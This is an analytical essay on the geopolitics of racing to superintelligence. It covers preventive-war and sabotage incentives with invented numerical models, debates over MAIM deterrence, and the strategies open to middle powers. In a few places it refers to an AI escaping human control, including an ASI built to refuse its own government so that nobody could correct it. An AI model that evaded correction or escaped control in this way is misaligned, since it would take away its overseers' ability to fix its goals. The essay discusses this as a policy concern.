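War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should both prefer a deal that gives them the same result without fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future power against a rival, but once it has that power, nothing forces it to keep the promise. The rival may therefore fight while it still has a chance of winning, even if neither side has misjudged the other.

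*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why AI makes this problem worse. World dominance might be worth so much that no penalty available today, such as a damaged reputation, would outweigh it. A government's intentions can also change, either because new leaders take over or because overwhelming power changes the current ones. So a rival might believe everything an American president says about present intentions and still fear what the United States would do with ASI.

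### When an attack pays

Suppose the status quo is worth 0.45 to the trailing state and defeat in the race is worth 0.05. An attack stops the leader and restores the status quo, but costs *c*, so it is worth 0.45 − *c*. If the trailing state thinks the leader will succeed with probability *p*, waiting is worth

0.45(1 − *p*) + 0.05*p* = 0.45 − 0.40*p*

The trailing state does better by attacking if *p*, the probability it gives to the leader succeeding, is greater than *c*/0.40, where *c* is the cost of attacking. If *c* is 0.20, it attacks once *p* is above 50%. If *c* is 0.40, it never gains by attacking, even if it is certain to lose the race.

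An attack can also fail, in which case the trailing state suffers the war's damage and the race continues. If the attack stops the leader with probability *s*, attacking is worthwhile only if *p* × *s* is greater than *c*/0.40. This makes timing difficult. An attack early in the race would probably work but may not be necessary. By late in the race, when the danger is obvious, the leader's AI may already be able to protect its data centres. The table gives an invented example.

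| Stage of the race | Leader succeeds if left alone (*p*) | Attack would stop it (*s*) | *p* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Late | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Very late | 95% | 20% | 19% |

When the cost of war is 0.20, an attack is worthwhile only if *p* × *s* exceeds 50%. It never does, so the trailing state never attacks, even though it ends up almost sure of defeat. When the cost is 0.15, the threshold is 37.5%, and attacking is worthwhile in the middle and late stages. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that trailing states get one last chance to stop the leader, but in this example a small difference in the cost of war determines whether they get a chance worth taking.

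Sabotage can be worthwhile even if it usually fails, as long as the lagging state loses little by trying. An operation that causes that state a loss of 0.02 and has a 20% chance of stopping the leader is worthwhile once *p* is above 25%. But sabotage can also lead to war. If the operation has a 5% chance of starting a war that causes a loss of 0.40, its expected loss doubles to 0.04 and the threshold rises to 50%. Governments are therefore more likely to try sabotage than open war, and how often they try it depends on how well they think they can control the consequences.

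### Two decisions about nuclear programmes

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964. American officials raised the idea of acting together with the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. The bomb did not let China dominate the United States, so the United States lost much less by waiting than a state would in the example above.

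In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq, before it began operating. Iraq then put far more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. An attack on an AI programme could likewise delay the leading state but push it to continue the work in secret.

These cases are poor guides to an AI race in other ways. The target had no nuclear weapons in either case, whereas the United States and China could both retaliate with theirs. Israel had to destroy only one building, but an AI developer can keep copies of its models in many places and move its research to other data centres. Israel also knew how long it could wait because a reactor has a starting date, while AI improves gradually. These differences make an attack on an AI programme less attractive. But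 a government that expects ASI to end its independence has more to lose by waiting than the United States had in 1964.

### What the trailing state can see

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, either predictable AI progress or a visible programme is enough to provoke an attack, because the state that is behind can use either one to work out when it will lose. In the worked example, both raise *p* while an attack can still succeed. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on Eric Drexler's blog, similarly argues that a leading state that becomes sure of winning may give the other side a reason to take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

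IAPS argues that China might fail to notice a very fast intelligence explosion, and that a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. If the explosion takes months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. IAPS also thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, China could have good information about American research and still not understand its significance.

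A leader can try to hide its progress, but secrecy is hard to keep and can backfire. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that the centralisation needed for tight security would make a programme easier to destroy in a single attack. Rivals may also draw conclusions from the secrecy itself. Suppose the trailing state thinks the leader has a 40% chance of success, and then the leader's laboratories stop publishing. If laboratories on course for ASI would stop publishing 90% of the time and other laboratories 50% of the time, the trailing state should raise its estimate to about 55%. An attack that is sure to work, at a cost of 0.20, then becomes worthwhile.

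Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike on incomplete information if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Even if Fearon is right that ASI could not defeat nuclear retaliation, a government that believes otherwise might attack.

A foreign government may also mistake private companies' work for the state's. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military experts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, by treating DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Mueller therefore advises a leading government not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that such a government has little control over companies that do so to attract investors.

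### Could faster progress be safer?

In the chapter "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. A state that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones will assume the worst and may strike early. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

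Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps adds the condition that leading governments and companies must be able to follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She expects AGI, once it exists, to help leaders avoid war by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She imagines separate national systems that use shared methods, so that governments at least agree on the likely consequences of their actions.

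Kreps regards visibility as calming and Amadori's team regards it as a trigger, but they have different situations in mind. Better information could prevent a war if a trailing state believes that the leader has a 60% chance of success and the true figure is 30%, but it could start one if the state believes the chance is 30% and the true figure is 60%. The Cuban missile crisis fits Kreps's argument badly because it began when American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles.

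Kreps's case also depends more on openness than on speed. A fast race in secret would give rivals less time to find out what was happening. She accepts that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind, and she suggests small steps that each side can verify. Brundage replies, in effect, that there may not be time for this. The United States and the Soviet Union took years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, while AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

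The two also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to being right, the dangerous period will be short anyway, and speeding up would bring little of the benefit Kreps hopes for.

### Deterrence by sabotage

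If trailing states are likely to attack a leader that gets too far ahead, fear of attack might keep the leader from racing. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this idea, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that aggressively pursues AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to do so even if they thought the leader would lose control of its AI, because an escaped superintelligence would threaten them as well.

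MAIM needs no treaty, since each state acts in its own interest. Sabotage would begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate through cyberattacks to the physical destruction of data centres or their power supplies. To keep the conflict limited, the authors want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see what happens inside their data centres, and place those centres far from cities. A state would leave its AI programme open to attack so that its rivals had less reason to panic.

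Oscar Delaney of IAPS separates the forecast that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the forecast into three steps, assuming that the United States leads.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has ASI (70%).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

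Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So even on a fairly favourable estimate, sabotage leads to a dangerous confrontation in two cases for every three in which it restrains the leader.

### The critics and the replies

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat behind MAIM is not credible. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could also prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage states to hurry. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other and ready to attack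 on ambiguous evidence.

Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Other critics focus on what states can know. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM lacks the clear red line that a nuclear strike provides. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that MAIM does not yet meet standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

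Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because they cannot trust a rival with ASI. On this view, governments can choose only whether to make the threats more stable. IAPS collects further answers, some from the literature and some its own. A vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that no NATO country would do so. A state could also reveal its red line by escalating slowly, starting with small acts of sabotage that leave time for negotiation.

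IAPS also disputes that sabotage would be ineffective, since computing power is still concentrated in places that are fairly easy to damage. Part of the disagreement is about what an attack has to achieve. RAND's critics consider what it would take to cripple a rival's whole AI industry, while Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. Six months would remove most of the nine-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates American laboratories have. China might not have to damage anything if it could convince the United States that it had hidden malicious code in American models, because the armed forces might then not dare to use them.

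These replies answer the objection about credibility better than the one about instability. Threats of minor sabotage are credible because states already carry out cyberattacks on each other, but such sabotage may not slow a determined leading state for long. The attacks most likely to stop the leading state are also most likely to start a war. Gradual escalation works only if that state can tell a warning from the start of a larger attack, which is difficult if it does not know who damaged its data centre or why.

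MAIM would be more acceptable to the leader if the trailing state also held back. IAPS expects the United States to react strongly if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to slow down in return. But each side would then need to check that the other was keeping its word, so deterrence without a treaty would end up needing much of what a treaty provides.

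### Why leaders might hold back

Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but doubt that states would readily do so over AI. Policymakers who dismiss the idea of superintelligence will not fight a war over it. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate it. It is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

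Disbelief in superintelligence also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. If the evidence for superintelligence becomes stronger, governments may take more care with their own systems at the same time as they become more afraid of their rivals' systems.

Rendall and colleagues accept that fear could still lead a state to risk war. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles that it could have tried to live with. They think a state is most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's best AI is clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Because AI is hard to measure, the trailing state might also overestimate its chances in a war. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

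A trailing state could also respond by automating its nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automated launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Automation would make retaliation more certain, but an error or a hacked sensor could start a nuclear war that no leader had chosen.

Mueller gives reasons why China in particular might not attack. Its leaders may be content to let Americans do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use, in which case destroying American laboratories would be self-defeating. They may also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. More generally, Mueller notes that hostility between states is common but war is rare, because leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. Japan's attack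 on the United States in 1941 is an exception that should worry anyone planning to win an AI race, because Japan's leaders acted out of strategic desperation.

An AI war might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Once fighting began, data centres would be ordinary military targets. Delaney likewise expects attacks on American AI facilities to seem less outlandish if the United States and China are already at war over Taiwan.

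### Giving the trailing state less reason to attack

Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives these beliefs probabilities of 85%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the previous ones are true, it puts the probability of defeat at 54%. In the worked example with a cost of 0.20, that is high enough to make an attack worthwhile. Lowering only the last probability from 80% to 70% reduces the probability of defeat to 48%, and an attack is no longer worthwhile.

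Public promises could help a little, since a government that breaks them damages its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that already dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use ASI against its rivals. The most effective measures depend on technology that does not yet exist. But a rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance for only a few years.

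Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to back up the promise with better intelligence and more resilient societies. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side faces sudden, total defeat. If he is right, *p* stays low and there is little reason to attack. If progress is sudden, his plan relies mainly on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces.

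This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI programmes staying vulnerable. In the worked example, dispersing and protecting data centres lowers *s*, and an attack that costs 0.20 is never worthwhile if its chance of success is 50% or less. But the leader can then race without fear of sabotage, and the trailing state loses its last means of stopping it. Large underground data centres also take years to build, so a trailing state that notices the construction has a reason to attack before it is finished.

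## What middle powers can do

According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a middle power can neither win the race to ASI nor stop it, so its security depends on how the superpowers behave. It still has choices, such as what to sell to the superpowers, which of them to side with, and whether to act with other countries. The value of these choices varies greatly among middle powers.

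### Which countries count

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that definitions draw on military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and even how a country's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI usually use the term for the advanced economies outside the United States and China. The policy writer Anton Leicht (2025) suggests the G20 without those two countries as a shorthand in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*

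Schwab and colleagues instead count any jurisdiction as a middle power if it hosts no developer of frontier models but has some influence over how people use them. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting unusually demanding rules for AI providers. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there. The definition doesn't treat either company as a frontier developer, because published estimates put their models under 10²⁶ training operations.

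These definitions fit the race models badly. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands belongs to the G20 in its own right, though few countries matter more to the chip supply. The definitions also ignore nuclear weapons, which put France and India in a very different position from Canada and Japan. The main chip suppliers have no nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed middle powers supply nothing quite as hard to replace.

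### Competing alone

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out the case for middle powers building their own frontier AI. By Leicht's account, the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, over a domestic cybersecurity concern. It used export controls because they were the strongest tool available, and US allies lost access, a side effect officials had not seriously considered. If the best AI brings decisive power and the United States is this unpredictable, a country that wants to stay sovereign needs its own frontier AI, whatever the price. Leicht still thinks access deals and mutual dependence are the better bet, but he sees growing evidence against that view.

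Competing with the United States in AI would be enormously expensive. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 14% and the European Union nearly 5%, though the underlying data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. The EU planned to build up to five "gigafactories" with about 500,000 advanced chips between them by 2028, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. By November 2026 the European plan had grown to seven sites for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026). In Ord's model of software progress, with λ at 0.5, a state with a fifteenth of America's computing power, roughly the EU's position, improves its AI about a quarter as fast.

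Europe is short of people and capital too. In 2022 about 8% of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8% in Britain, while most worked in the United States. EU start-ups received around 6% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. New data centres in Europe wait an average of four years for approval, which is longer than the whole race lasts in some forecasts.

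A rich country or bloc could still stay close behind the frontier. Negele and colleagues estimate that European companies were 6 to 12 months behind it in 2025. A model that far behind would not win a race to ASI, but it is useful insurance against a foreign supplier cutting off access. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if AI systems learn to improve themselves quickly, middle powers will never catch up.

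### Withholding supplies

A few middle powers could try to slow the AI race by refusing to supply the chips and chipmaking equipment it depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors. South Korean companies lead in making the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips.

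These refusals would take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan stopped shipping processors, or South Korea memory, builders of data centres would soon run short. If ASML stopped selling machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they have, unless ASML also refused to maintain them. Even a complete embargo would seriously delay a superpower without ending the race, because existing data centres would keep running. For example, if an embargo froze a stock of AI chips that would otherwise have doubled every year, after two years the superpower would have a quarter of the computing power it would have had without the embargo. With λ at 0.5, it would do research half as fast.

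The embargo would also work only until superpowers develop their own supply chains, which Amadori and his co-authors expect to take "a handful of years". This fits Sytsma's estimate of the time needed to build a chip factory but may be too short for lithography. According to Negele and colleagues, the laser alone in an EUV machine has 457,329 parts, and Nikon and Canon both failed to build a rival machine after spending billions. China's SiCarrier is now trying to build one under the code name "Mount Everest".

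The timing of an embargo on chipmaking supplies matters as much as the middle powers' market share. If ASI is a year away, the chips already installed may be enough to reach it, and if it is fifteen years away, the superpowers will probably have found other suppliers by then. An embargo would have the most effect between these extremes, but it would also give the target a strong reason to replace the embargoed supplies quickly. South Korea, for example, built up its own producers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019 (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026).

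So far the Netherlands has used its position on behalf of the United States, blocking sales of EUV machines to China under American pressure and later restricting some older models. Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. ASML relies on American technology, including lasers from its Cymer division, so US export law applies to its machines. Europe also depends on the United States for defence, cloud services and energy. Tighter restrictions on China would invite retaliation and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The EU cannot act quickly as a bloc because national governments issue most export licences. Taiwan is even less able to threaten the United States because it counts on American help against China.

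The threat of an embargo may be more useful for bargaining. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, recommends that American allies keep supplying chips in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. For the threat to be believable, they would in practice have to be willing to sell to China instead. Davidson concedes that this is far outside what politicians now consider. The strategy also has the opposite effect from an embargo, because chips keep flowing and the race speeds up, whichever superpower gets them.

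### Nuclear threats

Russia, France, Britain, India and a few other middle powers could threaten a superpower with nuclear weapons if it came too close to building ASI. Amadori and his co-authors consider such deterrence "exceedingly shaky" because any red line would be unclear and terminal.

A middle power that threatened a superpower with nuclear attack over its AI development would struggle to define what would trigger the attack. As critics of MAIM point out, a rival's progress is hard to observe, and no clear line marks the point of danger. A state that carried out the threat would probably be destroyed in return. Trade penalties can grow with the offence, whereas a nuclear attack on a superpower leaves little room for a second, firmer response.

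A superpower could therefore advance in steps that are each too small to justify a nuclear strike. Suppose each step adds a 2% risk that the threatening state will lose its independence. No sensible government would choose near-certain destruction to avoid a 2% risk, but after 30 steps the total risk is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). The threatening state could start with sabotage instead, as in MAIM, but then its nuclear weapons would serve mainly to deter reprisals.

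Nuclear weapons are better at protecting their owner than at stopping someone else's research. North Korea can deter an invasion, but it could not make the United States close a laboratory. Davidson advises nuclear-armed middle powers to keep forces that could survive a first strike, because this gives them more leverage in negotiations over how a superpower's ASI will behave. But if AI made weapons easier to find, small arsenals would lose their value first. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 37% chance of destroying all 100 weapons. With only ten weapons to destroy, the chance would be 90%.

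### The Vassal's Wager

A country that cannot stop the AI race can stake its independence on one of the racers, a strategy called the Vassal's Wager. The comparison to vassals is older than the race models. CNAS's *Vassals vs. Rivals* (2023) cites a 2018 prediction by the technologist Kai-Fu Lee that some countries would have no choice but to become a "vassal state" of the United States or China. Lee, however, was thinking of poor countries that would trade their data for AI services and economic help.

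The bet pays off only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its ASI, avoids a devastating war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. Suppose the chances are 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The chance of all four is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27

These figures are invented, and changing one usually changes the others. If the patron races harder, it might raise its chance of winning to 80% but lower its chances of keeping control and avoiding war to 60% each. The ally's bet would then succeed only 20% of the time, so an ally that helps its patron go faster may be reducing its own chance of success.

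Other connections help the ally, because a government careful enough to control its ASI may also be more likely to keep its promises. Suppose the patron is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful patron has a 95% chance of keeping control and a 95% chance of respecting its ally, while a reckless one has chances of 65% and 45%. The averages are still 80% and 70%, but the wager succeeds 29% of the time, because patrons that keep control are more likely to be trustworthy.

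A government deciding whether to make the bet should compare it with staying neutral. Neutrality offers no protection from an escaped ASI and little from a war between superpowers. Suppose the country has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of avoiding both, whichever superpower wins. The table gives invented chances that the winner respects the middle power's sovereignty, and the resulting chance that the country avoids both disasters and remains sovereign.

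| | Allied with A | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| A wins (60%) | 70% | 50% |
| B wins (40%) | 20% | 40% |
| Overall chance | 32% | 29% |

The figure for an ally is higher than 27% because even the rival might show mercy. Choosing a side adds only three percentage points, while war and loss of control account for 36 points of risk that the choice does not change. An alliance would be worth more if the ally's contribution decided who won, or if it gave the ally real influence over how carefully the patron proceeded.

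Dependence on the patron also begins long before anyone builds ASI. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* gives the example of India's French-made Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any major change, such as adding its own weapons. A country that runs its defences on a patron's AI would have the same problem with far more of its equipment.

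### Bargaining for an ASI that refuses

Davidson's plan, which the research group Forethought published in 2026, has a second stage in case one superpower becomes unbeatable. Middle powers would demand, while they still have something to offer, that the superpower design its ASI to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could then become far richer than everyone else, but its AI would not help it conquer anyone. In the optimistic case, the United States gives up only conquests it does not want, and gets foreign cooperation and fewer threats to its data centres in return.

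Patell and Guest, whose main concern is reassuring America's adversaries, suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. This would be easy to start and would signal good intentions, but it would be a weak safeguard because the US government could later have the passage removed.

A guarantee would be much harder to achieve. Developers cannot yet make an AI refuse a type of request reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can easily train the refusals away. Foreign governments would have to verify that every system, including any secret one, has the safeguard. An AI that refuses to plan an invasion might still invent something that makes one easier. The AI would also have to pass the restriction on to every later AI it helped build.

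Davidson points out that the restriction binds the United States only if it cannot remove the restriction by retraining the AI, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centres. The AI would therefore need enough political and military power to defeat its own government, and checking whether it had that power would be like predicting the winner of a civil war. Building such an AI would come close to losing control of AI on purpose, because nobody could correct the system if its other goals turned out to be wrong.

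Placing American AI chips abroad might achieve part of the same effect. Patell and Guest consider having the United States keep many of its chips in a country it does not control. It could use them remotely but would forfeit them if it attacked anyone. Middle powers are natural hosts. Davidson already wants them to build data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, and later to demand kill switches on data centres inside the United States.

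A superpower with ASI might seize the chips by force, or accept losing them because it stood to gain far more. If the host could destroy them at the first sign of aggression, the superpower would at least have to attack the host at the same time as its intended target. But such arrangements mostly constrain a superpower before it becomes dominant, so Davidson thinks middle powers should press their demands early, starting with a right to see the specifications of the AI that the US government uses.

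### Sovereign AI

Most governments are trying something more modest. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country tries to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. It describes four approaches: specialise, align, share and hedge.

Specialising means becoming indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have. Such a position can take decades to build (TSMC was founded in 1987), and nobody knows which companies AI developers will depend on in the 2030s. A country also has to hold on to what it builds. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* identifies robots and industrial AI as the most realistic opening, because Europe,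 Japan and South Korea have strong manufacturers and plenty of factory data. China is strong there too, so the opportunity lies mainly where buyers care more about security and reliability than about price. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* argues that a country needs both an economic contribution to an AI-driven world and some strategic leverage over it. Many promising industries would provide the economic contribution but not the leverage.

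Aligning is a peacetime form of the Vassal's Wager. The United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre venture. Negele and colleagues describe a related agreement under which it could import up to 500,000 cutting-edge chips a year, while investing in American data centres on a similar scale and matching US security standards. Chatham House calls the UAE a valued partner and "not a vassal state", but the UAE had money and energy to offer, and a poorer country would get worse terms. Any aligned country can lose access when its patron's priorities change, as Leicht says happened with Fable 5.

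The EU is the most developed example of sharing, with joint supercomputers, joint research programmes and a common AI law. Chatham House expects this to give Europe some bargaining power but no place at the frontier. Others want to pool frontier development. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also favours a joint effort. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests starting with India, France and Japan, on the model of Airbus.

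Pooling computing capacity would help middle powers only modestly, because the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, by ECFR's figures. If all other countries combined the remaining 10%, they would have two-fifteenths of the American share. In the earlier model, their software would then improve 37% as fast as in the United States, compared with 26% for the EU alone. ECFR hopes that such a group could find a cheaper route to advanced AI. If it did, it would become a third competitor in the race, which would make restraint harder in most of the games that researchers have modelled.

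Hedging means combining several suppliers so that the country doesn't depend on any one of them. Japan uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, works with SoftBank on telecommunications, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. This takes skilled engineers to make the parts work together, and it may make both Washington and Beijing suspicious. Open-weight models help, since no foreign government can switch off a model that a country runs on its own computers. But the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so a hedge against the United States partly relies on China continuing to give its models away. Mistral's Large 4 is a European alternative (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

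*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls middle powers that can manoeuvre between the two superpowers "technological swing states". How freely they can do this depends on what the superpowers want. Leicht expects balancing to work if AI is traded like oil, with both superpowers looking for customers. If the superpowers keep their best models as military secrets, a middle power will have to choose one of them as its patron and prove that it can protect what it receives.

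All four approaches can make a country richer and harder to bully. They do nothing directly about a superpower war or an AI that escapes control, and Chatham House does not present them as a response to either.

### A coalition to stop the race

A large enough coalition of middle powers would undermine the race model's starting assumption that no international mechanism can prevent dangerous AI. Amadori and his co-authors want middle powers to create such a mechanism without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict sales of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a country continued forbidden research, members would increase penalties in steps, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's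 output and 20% of its population.

Rich countries could easily meet the first threshold, since the EU alone has about 17% of world output. The second is harder because the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together have less than a tenth of the world's people. So the coalition would need India or several other populous countries, many of which care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

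The case for a coalition is that it avoids weaknesses in the other strategies. It can increase penalties gradually, which is not possible with nuclear threats. A superpower that retaliates has to punish many countries at once. If one superpower joined, the other would be isolated, so both might prefer an agreement to a race. Middle powers also have a strong common interest, because war or loss of control over AI would harm them whichever side they had chosen.

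Middle powers have shown some early signs of cooperation. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the effort, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UAE. Britain did not sign, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in his speech to the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global agreement.

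Existing laws fall far short of what the coalition would need. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the coalition plan's proponents are honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but that these requirements show why the plan cannot work. Members would have to commit everything irrevocably, and any of them could gain a great deal by defecting. Their governments have little money or political capital to spare for a global mission, and the US government would be furious at foreigners trying to regulate its economy. Leicht would rather see safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against criminals who use AI and keep their economies viable.

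A member's incentive to defect from an embargo depends on how much its exit would lower the chance of success. Suppose an embargo by ten countries has a 40% chance of stopping the race, and losing an ordinary member would lower this to 35%. If stopping the race is worth 100 to each country and taking part costs 3, staying in brings an ordinary member an expected benefit of 5, or 2 after the cost. It would therefore do better to leave if a superpower offered it privileged access to AI worth 4. Now suppose that losing the Netherlands would cut the chance to 10%. Staying in is then worth 30 to the Dutch, or 27 after the cost, so the superpower would have to offer them more than 27, though it would also have good reason to try.

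Much of the disagreement is about whether stopping the race is worth 100. A government that valued it at only 50 would not join even without a bribe, because as an ordinary member it would gain 2.5 from its contribution and lose 3. Leicht admits that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but says that using it would be economic suicide, though they might use it if the next few years go badly enough. In that case a coalition might form only in desperation, when the superpowers believed ASI was within reach and would put up with almost any sanction to get it.

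### If nobody gains a decisive advantage

The bleak outlook for middle powers depends heavily on the assumption that one superpower will win and be able to ignore everyone else. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive ASI, neither superpower could do so. Each would still want allies, customers and suppliers, and a middle power could switch sides if its patron treated it badly.

Davidson argues that in such a world, access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically important. Producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value they create. The rest goes to those who own the things that make the technology useful, such as factories, expert knowledge and relationships with suppliers, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies would help by keeping prices down, though relying on foreign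 companies for automation could still reduce a country's diplomatic influence.

A superpower that fails to gain a decisive advantage over its rival could still overpower Canada or the Netherlands. Nuclear deterrence protects countries that have the weapons, and others only as far as an ally is willing to risk nuclear war for them. A middle power without nuclear weapons would depend on a superpower's promise for its security, much as it does today, though AI might widen the gap between them in conventional and cyber power.

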